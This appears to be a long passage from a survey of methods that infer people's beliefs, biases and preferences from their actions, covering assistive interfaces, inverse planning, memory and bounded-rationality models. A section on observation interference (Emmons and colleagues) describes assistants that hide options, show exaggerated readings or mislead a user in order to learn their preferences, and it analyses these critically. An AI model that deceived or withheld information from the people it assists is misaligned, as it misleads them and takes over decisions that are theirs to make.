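Researchers who infer beliefs from actions cannot check the result by observing a person's beliefs directly. Many of them build an assistant that uses the inferred belief and see whether people do better with its help. Others plant a false belief and test whether a method can find it. Finding a planted belief is better evidence, but researchers can rarely control what a real person believes. They can control what simulated users believe, but these users may not make mistakes the way people do.

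### Mistakes about the situation

In *Assisted Perception*, the assistant that Reddy and colleagues built picks the display that should minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between its own belief and the user's:

$$D = \sum_s b(s) \log \frac{b(s)}{b_{\text{user}}(s)}$$

Here $b$ is the assistant's belief and $b_{\text{user}}$ is the belief it expects the user to form. The gap is zero if the two beliefs agree. Suppose the assistant is certain that Nadia has walked into the study, while she thinks she is equally likely to be in the study or the kitchen. The gap is then log 2, or 0.69. Saying "sofa" would raise her belief in the study to 80 per cent and cut the gap to 0.22. If the assistant had learned that Nadia doesn't know where the sofa is, it would name something else.

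Twelve people each did four tasks. In the first two, the assistant used a limitation that the researchers assumed, and in the last two it had to learn the limitation from behaviour. In the table, $F$ compares the effect of the assistant with the variation that the assistant does not explain, and $p$ is the probability of an $F$ at least this large if the assistant made no difference.

| Task | What the assistant was compared with | Outcome measured | Result | Order of conditions |
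|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits | Random rows of pixels | Correct guesses | F(1, 5452) = 7.97, p < 0.01 | Mixed |
| Driving | Delayed picture | Game score | F(1, 11) = 41.01, p < 0.001 | Balanced |
| Navigation | Unselected messages | Time to reach the goal | F(1, 11) = 18.02, p < 0.01 | Assistant last |
| Lunar Lander | True tilt reading | Average tilt | F(1, 11) = 6.30, p < 0.05 | Assistant last |

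In the digit task, participants guessed a handwritten digit while its 28 rows of pixels appeared one at a time. The assistant chose the rows it expected to be most informative. Participants guessed far more accurately with its choices than when the rows appeared from top to bottom, but only slightly more accurately than when they appeared in random order (74.2 per cent correct against 71.7 per cent). The significance test counts thousands of guesses, but these came from only twelve people, and successive guesses about the same digit tend to agree, so the $p$-value is probably too small. The researchers had also imposed the one-row limit, so the task shows that an assistant can choose useful information but doesn't show that it can discover what someone believes.

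The driving game froze the picture for a quarter of a second at a time. The assistant predicted the car's current position and drew the car there instead, which helped a great deal. It modelled the driver as believing that every picture is current. But the drivers knew that the picture was delayed. On a scale of 1 to 7, their average agreement that they could tell was 6.83. They steered by the old picture anyway because they could not adjust to the delay. The model therefore described their steering well, and the assistant worked, even though the model was wrong about what they believed.

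The navigation task, on the grid with the incomplete map, is the best evidence of the four that the method can find a real person's belief rule. Reddy and colleagues knew that people would have to ignore messages about the missing objects, so the correct value of $\theta$, the weight given to those messages, was 0. The assistant started at 1 and learned the correct value from the participants' moves. A version that did not learn kept naming objects that were missing from the map, and people reached their goals more slowly with its help. But the search was easy because it covered only a single number, which described exactly the bias the researchers had introduced. Pooling the participants' data was safe only because they all had the same bias.

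In the Lunar Lander experiment, nobody knew beforehand whether or how players misperceived the craft's tilt. The assistant inferred that players saw the craft as more level than the indicator showed, by an amount that varied between players, so it exaggerated the tilt on the indicator. Players then kept the craft more level, perhaps because they had been underestimating the tilt. But they may instead have seen the tilt correctly and reacted too late, in which case the exaggerated indicator would have prompted them to act sooner.

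Practice could also explain the improvement, since players always had the assistant second. Reddy and colleagues could not balance the order because the system had to learn from the players' unassisted games, and the same was true of the learning assistant in the navigation task. They note that performance stayed roughly level before the assistant arrived and improved sharply when it did. Gradual practice would not produce that pattern, though trying harder with a new system might.

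Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether more accurate beliefs caused the improvement, because they did not measure the participants' beliefs. They were able to measure the beliefs of simulated users. In a simulated house with 1,640 possible positions, the assistant raised the probability that users assigned to their true position from about 18 to 49 per cent (geometric averages). Every user reached the goal with the assistant, compared with 73 per cent without it. However, the researchers gave this assistant an exact model of how users formed beliefs, so it did not have to infer one.

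### Telling drivers what they need to know

An assistant can also give people accurate beliefs that don't help them. In *MIRROR*, Chen, Fong and Soh (2022) had 21 people drive a simulated car along a motorway in thick fog. An assistant could highlight other cars on a display or describe them aloud. One version tried to match the driver's belief to its own, as in *Assisted Perception*. Another used the same model of the driver, but worked out which information would improve the driving enough to justify the interruption.

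The belief-matching version highlighted and spoke more than five times as much, but driving did not improve significantly. It kept telling people that there was no car behind them. Of the 21 participants, 14 said they were most comfortable with the quieter assistant and seven with the belief-matching one. One participant found the belief-matching assistant both annoying and reassuring.

A third version copied the drivers' past actions without modelling what they could see. In earlier tests with simulated users, models of this kind had predicted actions best but led to worse assistance. An assistant needs to predict what people will do after it tells them something new, and a model can fail at this even if it fits their past behaviour closely. A good fit to actions is therefore weak evidence that a model represents people's beliefs correctly.

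Chen and colleagues could independently check part of their model because they knew how thick the fog was. Using the model on data from six drives, they inferred that people could see cars beside them but not far ahead or behind, which was about right. They still doubt that such data can fully separate what drivers see from how they like to drive.

### Mistakes about the rules

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy and colleagues try to infer a player's internal dynamics model from the player's actions. Researchers normally learn a system's physics by recording which state follows each action, but these records show only the real physics, not which state the player expected.

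Their method, **inverse soft Q-learning**, finds the expected states indirectly. Let $T(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability that the player expects action $a$ to lead from state $s$ to $s'$. For each practice task $i$, the observer knows the reward function $R_i$. If the player plans well under their own idea of the physics, the action values satisfy the soft Bellman equation with $T$ in place of the real probabilities:

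$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\Big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q_i(s',a')}\Big]$$

The method adjusts $T$ and the action values together to make this total as small as possible:

$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)\,\text{observed}} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2$$

The first part is small when the observed actions are probable under the policy $\pi_i$, which applies the softmax rule to $Q_i$. In the second part, $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and $\rho$ sets the penalty for violating it. The penalty forces one set of expected rules to account for the player's actions on every task. Otherwise the action values could fit any behaviour, and the actions could not be used to infer $T$.

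Many sets of rules may still fit, especially if there is only one task. Reddy and colleagues therefore also tried an **action-intent prior**, which assumes that players expect only things that could really happen but may be wrong about which control makes them happen:

$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a'} f(a' \mid s,a)\; T_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a')$$

Here $f(a' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that someone who chooses $a$ in state $s$ expects the real effect of $a'$. For example, a player may press "left" expecting to move left, when the button moves them down. This assumption improved the estimates for simulated users who confused the buttons in the same way everywhere. It helped only sometimes when the confusion varied from place to place.

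Once the system has learned $T$, it can help without knowing the player's goal. It works out where the player expects an action to lead, then performs the action that will really lead there. If the player who wants to go left presses the wrong button, the craft still goes left.

In one simulation, the user believed that objects have no inertia and that the arrow keys control speed rather than acceleration. Inverse soft Q-learning inferred both mistaken beliefs. In another, simulated users with scrambled buttons tried to reach a target on a grid. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards because it assumed that the users knew what the buttons really did. It inferred accurate rewards once the researchers gave it the users' beliefs about the buttons, which inverse soft Q-learning had inferred from tasks with known rewards. Another method, which inferred the rewards and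 beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first.

These simulations show that accounting for a person's false belief can correct a wrong inference about what they want, but the simulated users made only the mistakes that the method allowed for.

### Eighteen actions a minute

In the study with real people, twelve played a harder version of Lunar Lander, controlling both the engine and the side thrusters. Each played 45 games with the assistant and 45 without, in balanced order. Because some players had the assistant first, the system learned from the unassisted games of earlier participants. The researchers later fitted the model to each person's own unassisted games and got the same result.

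The physics of a slower game, with weaker forces and a craft that takes longer to respond, best explained the players' actions. With the assistant, players landed successfully far more often (F(1, 11) = 109.58) and crashed far less (F(1, 11) = 126.33), with $p$ below 0.0001 for both. They also took 84 actions a minute, up from 18, and switching quickly between thrusters helped them keep the craft steady.

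This is a much larger effect than in the tilt experiment, and the order of play cannot explain it. But a player who knows how fast the game runs and cannot keep up would also act as if it were slower. The assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would help that player too. Reddy and colleagues similarly suggest that people may know the real physics but find it too hard to plan with, and so use a simplified version. The experiment is good evidence that the slower game usefully describes how people play, but much weaker evidence that they believe the game is that slow.

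Recordings of brain activity can provide information that actions do not. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* reports an experiment in which subjects moved a cursor using only their neural activity. The researchers inferred each subject's internal model of how that activity would move the cursor. Some of the activity was consistently correct according to the inferred model but sent the real cursor the wrong way. The cursor's movements alone would not have revealed this, because they contain much less information than the neural activity that produced them.

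### Animals chasing fireflies

Because an animal cannot report its reward function, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) tried to infer rewards and beliefs together in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. They assume that the animal chooses the best actions given its flawed beliefs about the world, and they call this behaviour "rational but not optimal".

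In the test task, a target called the "firefly" flashes once on a virtual plain and disappears. The animal has to steer to where the target was and stop. There are no landmarks, so the animal must track its position from the movement of the ground beneath it. The experimenter sees where the animal is and how it steers, but not its noisy impression of how fast it is moving.

Kwon and colleagues first train a neural network to plan over beliefs for a whole family of imaginary animals. The network takes a set of parameters $\theta$ as an input, covering the animal's rewards, its idea of the physics and the noise in its senses, and outputs the best action for an animal with those parameters. This avoids having to train a new agent for every hypothesis. The system then guesses a value of $\theta$, generates sequences of observations that the animal might have had, and works out the beliefs that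 would have followed. It adjusts $\theta$ to make the observations and actions more probable:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{l} \sum_t \Big(\log P(o_t^{(l)} \mid s_t; \theta) + \log \pi(a_t \mid b_t^{(l)}; \theta)\Big)$$

Here $l$ numbers the generated sequences. The system repeats the cycle with the improved $\theta$ until the estimate settles.

From 500 attempts to find a firefly, the method closely recovered the parameters of simulated agents. Kwon and colleagues tested it only on agents from the family they had trained, in which rewards and beliefs affect behaviour in distinguishable ways. The method would still return a best-fitting $\theta$ for an animal whose steering followed some other principle.

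Other researchers have studied real animals on the same kind of task. In *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task*, monkeys and people compensated when the experimenters pushed them off course or changed the sensitivity of the joystick. They became less accurate when the moving ground gave them less information. This is what one would expect if they kept updating a belief about where they were. *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex* reports recordings from three monkeys as they steered to the vanished target. The researchers decoded hidden features of the situation from the monkeys' neural activity, and these predicted the monkeys' errors on individual attempts. This neural evidence supports the claim that the errors come from something like a mistaken belief, but the study does not test whether Kwon and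 colleagues' method would find the same belief.

### Forgetting what one saw

Zhu and colleagues used a simulated maze to test their model of forgetting, in which each remembered sighting has probability $\theta$ of becoming blank at every step. A user sees an object in a room at the bottom of the maze and must then go to the matching object at the end of one of two corridors.

Let $\tilde o_i$ be what the user now remembers of observation $i$. The belief about the present state adds up every possible history that could have led there:

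$$\tilde b(s_t) \propto \sum_{s_0, \dots, s_{t-1}} P(s_0)\, P(\tilde o_0 \mid s_0) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(\tilde o_i \mid s_i)\, P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, a_{i-1})$$

In the maze, someone who remembers the object knows which corridor to take, and someone who has forgotten every sighting is back to 50–50.

The simulated users learn to plan around their poor memories. If $\theta$ is 0.4, one sighting has only a 22 per cent chance of surviving a three-step walk ($0.6^3$). Looking for three steps in a row before setting out raises the chance that at least one sighting survives to 37 per cent. Zhu and colleagues found that users with this memory did collect extra sightings. Users with $\theta$ at 0.7 went back to check the object again, and those who forgot everything at once picked a corridor at random without looking. The extra looking and the trips back would seem pointless to an observer who assumed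 the users had perfect memories.

To infer $\theta$, an observer has to consider every sequence of memories the user might have, and the number of sequences quickly becomes unmanageable. Zhu and colleagues use a **nested particle filter**, which keeps a limited sample of possibilities. The outer sample contains candidate values of $\theta$. For each value, an inner sample contains sequences of memories that a user with that value might have. After every move, the filter simulates another step of forgetting in each sequence, then calculates the resulting belief and how likely the user's move would be given that belief. It then gives more weight to the sequences and values of $\theta$ that predicted the move best.

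Suppose a user sees the object, takes two steps away and turns back. Before the turn, the observer thinks $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.7. Suppose also that users turn back 2 per cent of the time if they remember the object and 80 per cent if they don't. If $\theta$ is 0.7, there is a 91 per cent chance that the user has forgotten the object after two steps, so they would turn back about 73 per cent of the time. Seeing the turn therefore raises the probability that $\theta$ is 0.7 from 50 to 97 per cent. The observer also becomes almost certain that the user has forgotten the object, so a single move provides evidence about both the user's general memory and their present belief.

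Zhu and colleagues ran the filter on users with eleven different values of $\theta$, from 0 to 1. After 100 steps, the average error in the estimate was 0.0087, with a standard error of 0.0035. The error fell by 90 per cent by step 45 and by 95 per cent by step 78. Some values were hard to tell apart at first. When the true value was 0.4, for example, the filter also gave 0.6 substantial probability for much of the run.

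All of these users were simulated, and the filter knew the maze, the form of the memory model and the eleven possible values. The small error shows that the filter can distinguish different rates of forgetting by the behaviour they produce. It does not show that people forget in this way, and Zhu and colleagues say their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users. A real person might also turn back out of anxiety or thoroughness, and the filter would count that as forgetting.

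*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* estimated a simulated person's beliefs from what the person could see, not from their actions. The estimates were closer to the person's beliefs than the true state was, so a robot that assumed the person knew where everything was would have made larger errors.

The evacuation model of Chen, Cova and colleagues got 91 per cent of the beliefs right on a benchmark with two beliefs to infer, compared with 74 per cent for AutoToM. Its predicted actions changed when the researchers altered the beliefs inside it, which shows that it uses those beliefs in its predictions. A resident in a real fire may still have acted for other reasons.

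### An assistant that controls what people see

The tilt assistant gives players a more accurate belief by showing them a false reading. This may be harmless in a game, but the false reading would mislead a co-pilot who read the same indicator correctly. It would also mislead a player who learned to judge the tilt better, if the assistant kept exaggerating it. Reddy and colleagues' method assumes that people keep interpreting the display in the same way, although they report that people's performance tends to improve when they adapt to the assistant.

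*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an assistant with no aims of its own would ever need to keep anything from the person it helps. It uses a game in which a human and an AI assistant have the same reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The assistant **interferes with observations** if it gives the human less information when it could have given more with the same effect on everything else. One signal gives less information than another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing the true state, but not the other way round.

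By this definition, exaggerating the tilt is not interference as long as each true angle has its own reading, because anyone who knew the rule could convert the readings back to the true angles. The objection to exaggerating the tilt is that the player doesn't know the rule. Emmons and colleagues use a separate term, "observe naively", for people who take what they see at face value, as if nobody had interfered with it.

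Emmons and colleagues found three situations in which the best assistant does interfere. In the first, it **knows something the human doesn't** and has no other way to pass it on. For example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on the user's computer. Its best policy is to leave the others off the list. Even a user who assumes the list is complete will then choose well. They proved that an assistant never has to interfere like this if it has no private information or can send the user messages freely, though in practice messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. They also proved that there is always a best policy that avoids interference when interference is judged over the whole policy rather than action by action. A user who knows that the assistant removes only unsuitable versions learns more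 from the short list than from the full one.

In the second situation, the assistant is trying to learn the human's preferences. Suppose a user has to choose between two computers that are both built for ordinary processing. The assistant could make one look like a graphics machine, see which the user picks, and use the answer when it later chooses for them. This is harder to accept than the shortened list, because the user makes a real choice based on false information. The incentive to mislead depends on the user always picking whatever looks best at the time and never using a choice to communicate. It disappears if the two can talk freely.

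The third reason for interference comes from how the human makes errors. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. Someone who always picks the better option does equally well with both. A Boltzmann-rational user with $\beta = 1$ does slightly better with the summary, so the assistant should hide the manual.

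The averaged-state likelihood reverses this advice. After reading the summary, a user who chooses in that way imagines one of the two possible values and acts as if it were the true one. The table gives the average reward that each kind of user would earn:

| How the user chooses | Full manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better setting | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Boltzmann formula applied to expected values | 3.86 | 3.93 |
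| Averaged-state likelihood | 3.86 | 3.46 |

An assistant could therefore decide to withhold the manual or show it depending only on which formula its designers chose for human error. The manual does worse because it sometimes reveals that the choice hardly matters, and a Boltzmann-rational user is then more likely to pick the worse option. Emmons and colleagues instead attribute the summary's benefit to a long manual being easier to misread, but the formula doesn't represent a document's length. Before an assistant hid anything on the basis of this formula, its designers would need evidence that it fits the errors real users make.

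In another simulation, a user chose among five products. The user could see one part of each product's value, and the assistant knew the other part for some of them. The assistant could also hide products. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which effectively made the choice for the user. When the user was more reliable, hiding too many products made less use of what the user knew. An assistant that underestimated its user's competence would therefore take over decisions that the user could have made better.

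Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could tell people when they are interfering and let them override it. An assistant could label its tilt indicator as exaggerated. But players who read the label might start to correct for the exaggeration, and the assistant would then have to learn how they now read the indicator before it could help them again.

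## Whether mistakes come from beliefs or from planning

People often know the facts and still act badly on them, and an assistant that corrects beliefs can do little to help in those cases. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer who blames a false belief will attribute one that the smoker does not hold, while an observer who assumes the behaviour reflects what the smoker wants will conclude that the smoker does not want to quit.

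### Giving in to temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans and colleagues model a person who can be mistaken about the world, inconsistent over time, or both. They describe the person by a reward function, a starting belief, a discount rate $k$, a rationality coefficient $\beta$ and a type. The type determines whether the person discounts the future at all and, if so, whether they foresee how this will affect their later choices.

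The discounting is **hyperbolic**, which means a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. If $k$ is 1 and a step is a day, 100 dollars today is worth 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth only 55. Thirty days earlier, the same sums are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. Ordinary discounting never reverses a preference like this, because each extra day of delay shrinks both sums by the same factor.

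When the person looks ahead to a choice $d$ steps away, the value of an action there is

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the person expects to take in it. If they are unsure of the state, the model also averages over their belief. A **naive** planner expects to weigh future options just as they do now, and so predicts $a'$ using a delay of $d+1$. A **sophisticated** planner knows that they will discount afresh when the time comes, and predicts $a'$ using a delay of zero.

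Alice, who set out for the vegetarian café and ended up eating doughnuts, is naive. Beth, who took a detour, is sophisticated. Suppose that doughnuts bring each of them 10 on arrival and subtract 10 one step later, while the café brings 2 on arrival and 5 one step later. With $k$ at 1, the two places are worth:

| | Doughnut shop | Vegetarian café |
|---|---|---|
| From the start (5 and 8 steps away) | 0.24 | 0.72 |
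| From next to the doughnut shop (1 and 4 steps away) | 1.67 | 1.23 |

Alice sets out for the café and changes her mind at the last moment. Beth knows that the short route would end in doughnuts, so she values it at only 0.24 from the start. She instead takes a ten-step detour to the café, which she values at 0.60.

Alice's mistake is still a false belief, but about herself, not the restaurants. Beth has no false beliefs. But if there were no detour, she would go straight to a nearer doughnut shop, four steps away. With discounting, the doughnuts are worth 0.33 to her from there, even though without discounting they are worth nothing and the café is worth 7. A belief-based model that assumed she prefers the café could explain this choice only by attributing to her a belief she does not hold, such as that the café is shut.

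### One walk, several explanations

To infer preferences, Evans and colleagues calculate how probable the observed route is for each combination of the five properties, then apply Bayes' rule. If the observer knows that Alice is well informed about the restaurants, her route suggests either a lot of noise or naive planning. If she plans naively, she must prefer the café to doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not strongly enough to walk past the doughnut shop.

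Beth's route is more ambiguous because it also leads past a Noodle Shop. Suppose the Noodle Shop is closed and the observer doesn't know whether Beth knew. She may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have gone for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. The second explanation requires that she both believed the shop was open and strongly liked noodles. If she knew it was closed, the observer learns nothing from the walk about how much she likes noodles.

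More observations can help, but counting visits may mislead. In another example, the same person eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, because they took Beth's detour on the trip that ended there. The probability rises if the observer initially considers very noisy behaviour less likely. A model that leaves out time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise.

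Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the person was well informed and saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for both Alice's and Beth's routes, ahead of a wish for variety or a liking for long walks. In the second, 71 people saw one of the routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the same three explanations highest for each route. Temptation ranked lower because it fits only a narrow range of rewards.

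In the third experiment, 50 people saw the two doughnut trips and the café trip, and 54 per cent concluded that the person preferred the café. This is close to the model's 59 per cent, but too close to an even split to show that most people would draw this conclusion. It is better evidence that people do not simply count visits, because if they did, almost everyone would have answered "doughnuts".

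As with the student and the food trucks, agreement with onlookers doesn't show that the inferred preferences are right. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a standard other than human judgement.

### People who stop thinking too soon

Besides giving in to temptation, people with true beliefs can act badly because they don't think far enough ahead. Someone may know that the front door locks itself and still leave without the keys. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) models such a person as a planner with a limited budget for thinking. The planner considers possible moves until the budget runs out, carries out a partial plan that leads somewhere promising, and then plans again. The budget varies at random and is rarely very small or very large.

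The model was tested on a puzzle in which a player wants one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once, so a player who uses a key too early can permanently lose access to the gem. An observer who uses the Boltzmann formula in the usual way assumes that the player has already worked out where every move leads, and therefore interprets this mistake as an unlikely slip or as a sign of a different goal.

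Eight people watched ten attempts, six of them clumsy or unsuccessful, and judged which gem the player was after. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of the limited planner model and 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann model. The sample is tiny, and the comparison again measures agreement with onlookers rather than accuracy about the player's actual goal. A more direct test used 150 attempts at the puzzle by five real people whose goals the researchers knew. After three-quarters of each attempt, the most probable goal under the limited planner model was correct 79 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

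*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of mistake. Its simulated person can carry out the wrong action by accident or briefly confuse the goal with a similar one. In one attempt at the gem puzzle, the player uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and gets stuck at the second. The 18 onlookers recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the player would now fail. The Boltzmann model's guess shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the player could still get without a key.

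In a second task, a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. When the blocks spelled "paer", the 27 onlookers and the full model inferred "pear", while the Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves from there. But the Boltzmann model did about as well as the full model on short-sighted plans in this task, probably because the player had to undo only one or two moves. Whether an observer treats forgetting the keys as a slip or as bad planning hardly matters if the person turns back after one step, but it does matter if they walk to the bus stop first.

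### Measuring how far people think

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate the thinking budget itself. If $\pi_n$ is the policy of someone who stops after $n$ steps of thought, the probability of an action is

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_n P(n)\, \pi_n(a \mid s)$$

This has the same form as the averaged-state likelihood, with amounts of thinking in place of believed states. Jacob and colleagues fit the reward function and the distribution $P(n)$ together. The calculation takes little compute if the planning method improves its answer step by step, because one long run also produces the answers for every shorter run.

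They illustrate the idea with a person in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the route to the orange star becomes harder to find but stays the same length, the person goes to the blue star instead. The Boltzmann formula cannot explain the change because every action has the same value as before. In simulated mazes, their model predicted 44 per cent of moves correctly and the Boltzmann model 20 per cent, but the simulated people did have limited budgets, as their model assumes.

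Human chess players are a harder test. Jacob and colleagues used about 75,000 moves to estimate how many positions players search before they move. The estimates rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. But a model that varied this search budget predicted only slightly more moves correctly (44.2 per cent) than one that varied a different part of the search (43.8 per cent). In a game where players describe colours to each other, modelling the budget made almost no difference to accuracy. The rise with skill and time is therefore stronger evidence for the estimated budgets than the improvement in prediction.

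### Could a shallow plan be a false belief?

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that a player who seems to hold a false belief may only be planning with a simplified version of the real rules. This player and one who believes the simplified rules calculate the same action values, so their behaviour looks the same. Alanqary and colleagues' simulated player similarly ignores doors when judging distances, so it often moves like someone who thinks the doors are unlocked.

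This reply is good enough for many purposes. The Lunar Lander assistant only needs to know where a player expects the craft to go, and an observer inferring rewards can use the simplified rules regardless of what the player would say about them. But the reply works only while the simplification stays the same. It can change from one minute to the next as people plan more or less carefully, whereas a belief should change in response to new evidence.

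Suppose Maya has used her only key on the first door and is now stuck at the second. She may have thought that the second door was unlocked, or she may have known it was locked and not thought that far ahead. The two explanations lead to different predictions about similar puzzles:

| | She thinks the second door is unlocked | She knows it is locked but plans only a few moves |
|---|---|---|
| She has more time but no new facts | Same mistake | Fewer mistakes |
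| Someone tells her it is locked | Fewer mistakes | Little change |
| Someone asks her whether it is locked | She says no | She says yes |
| She starts right in front of it, without a key | She tries to walk through | She fetches a key |

In the chess results, players search deeper in games that give them **more time**, as limited planning predicts. Players can see the whole board and nearly all of them know the rules, so they have little to be wrong about, and more time would not correct a fixed misunderstanding of the rules. However, people choose which kind of chess to play, and those who prefer slow games may think further ahead anyway. Comparing the same players at different speeds would be a fairer test.

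The delayed driving game in *Assisted Perception* shows the value of asking people what they believe, because the drivers' answers ruled out the belief that the model attributed to them. The evidence from Lunar Lander is less clear. Players rated their intuitive understanding of the physics at an average of 4.58 out of 7 without the assistant, where 4 is neutral, and 6.00 with it. Players who firmly believed that the game was slower than it was might have given a rating higher than 4.58, at least before the first few crashes. But none of the ten statements that players rated was about how far they expected the craft to fall in the next second, which is what the model is supposed to have inferred.

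Asking Maya about the second door may also make her think of it, which would change the behaviour the question is meant to explain. Telling her about the door has the same drawback. Forgetting, as in Zhu and colleagues' maze, is even harder to classify, because either a reminder or a moment's thought may bring the fact back. No single row of the table is enough to identify the cause of a mistake, but someone who improves with extra time, gives the right answer when asked and gains nothing from being told is very unlikely to have a false belief.

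The source of a mistake affects what a helper should do. If Maya doesn't know the door is locked, the helper should tell her. If she does know, a hint about her first move would help more, which is the kind of help Jacob and colleagues suggest for their short-sighted maze walker.

Researchers can run similar tests on language models. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) covers 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b in a grid world where the best move is always known. The researchers compare the action the model takes when forced to answer at once with the one it takes after writing out its reasoning, which tests the effect of more time with the facts held constant. They also train probes, simple classifiers that estimate from the model's internal activity what state it takes itself to be in. If a probe identifies the true state and the model still makes a bad move, the fault may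 lie in planning or preference. The probe may also be misleading, because it can pick up information that the model does not use when it chooses.

### What mistakes reveal about wants

It seems natural that a perfectly rational person would be the easiest to learn from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this is often wrong, provided that the observer knows how the person is irrational. They start from the ordinary Bellman equation for someone who acts optimally:

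$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Each bias changes one part of it. Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann average produces random errors. Changing $p$ produces optimism, pessimism or an exaggerated sense of control, all of which are false beliefs about the rules. Lowering $\gamma$ makes the person short-sighted, and distorting $r$ makes losses count more than gains.

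Chan and colleagues give the example of a driver merging onto a road. A rational driver, who plans well ahead, merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, so an observer cannot tell which preference they have. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't. If the two preferences are equally likely at first, the observer learns nothing about the preference from the rational driver and gains one bit of information from the short-sighted one.

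Random errors can help for a similar reason. Someone who never errs will always choose an option worth 8 over one worth 5 or 7. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta$ at 1 chooses it 95 per cent of the time over the option worth 5 and 73 per cent of the time over the one worth 7. An observer who knows $\beta$ can therefore work out from these frequencies how much better the option is.

Chan and colleagues tested this on 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. For every bias except the one about losses and gains, at least one strength of the bias led to better inferences than rational behaviour, given enough data. Many other strengths led to worse inferences, especially at the extremes, so irrationality does not improve inference in general. The people were simulated, and the observer knew exactly which bias they had and how strong it was. When the observer instead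 treated a biased person as rational with random errors, its inferences could be worse than the prior. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming random errors.

### People who are still learning

All these models assume that a person keeps making the same kinds of mistake. But someone with a new film subscription may try westerns and comedies for months before discovering that they like thrillers best. Their early choices reflect a mistaken belief about their own tastes, and so about the reward function itself.

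In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can learn from such a person's choices alone. They first considered a no-regret learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can find the best option by assuming it is the learner's latest choice, but is not guaranteed to learn anything else. For example, a viewer who watches only thrillers from the first night onwards may like all films equally or enjoy only thrillers.

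An observer can learn more from a Boltzmann-rational learner whose estimates of the rewards gradually become correct. Such a viewer keeps choosing the other kinds of film now and then, in proportion to how good they seem. The observer counts the choices and infers the difference in reward between options $a$ and $a'$ from the ratio of the counts:

$$\hat{R}(a) - \hat{R}(a') = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{n(a)}{n(a')}$$

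If the viewer has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 westerns, and $\beta$ is 1, thrillers are worth 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than westerns. The viewer's early experiments distort these figures, but less so as the viewer learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the total error, which is looser if the viewer rarely chooses one of the options. They conjecture that an observer can also eventually match the choice probabilities that the learner will settle on.

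The method requires a known value of $\beta$ and assumes that people choose westerns because westerns seem fairly good. Someone who watches a few to find out what they are like is planning over beliefs, and the formula would wrongly attribute those choices to liking westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every option, which is not how people with limited capacities choose.

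### The same method on language models

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used the approach of Evans and colleagues on a different kind of agent. They had three language models play games in which a player's own earnings can conflict with a partner's earnings or with the environment. A small contribution to a shared fund could mean that the model cares little about its partner, discounts later benefits or fails to think ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore fit the weights the model gives to each outcome together with a description of how it chooses:

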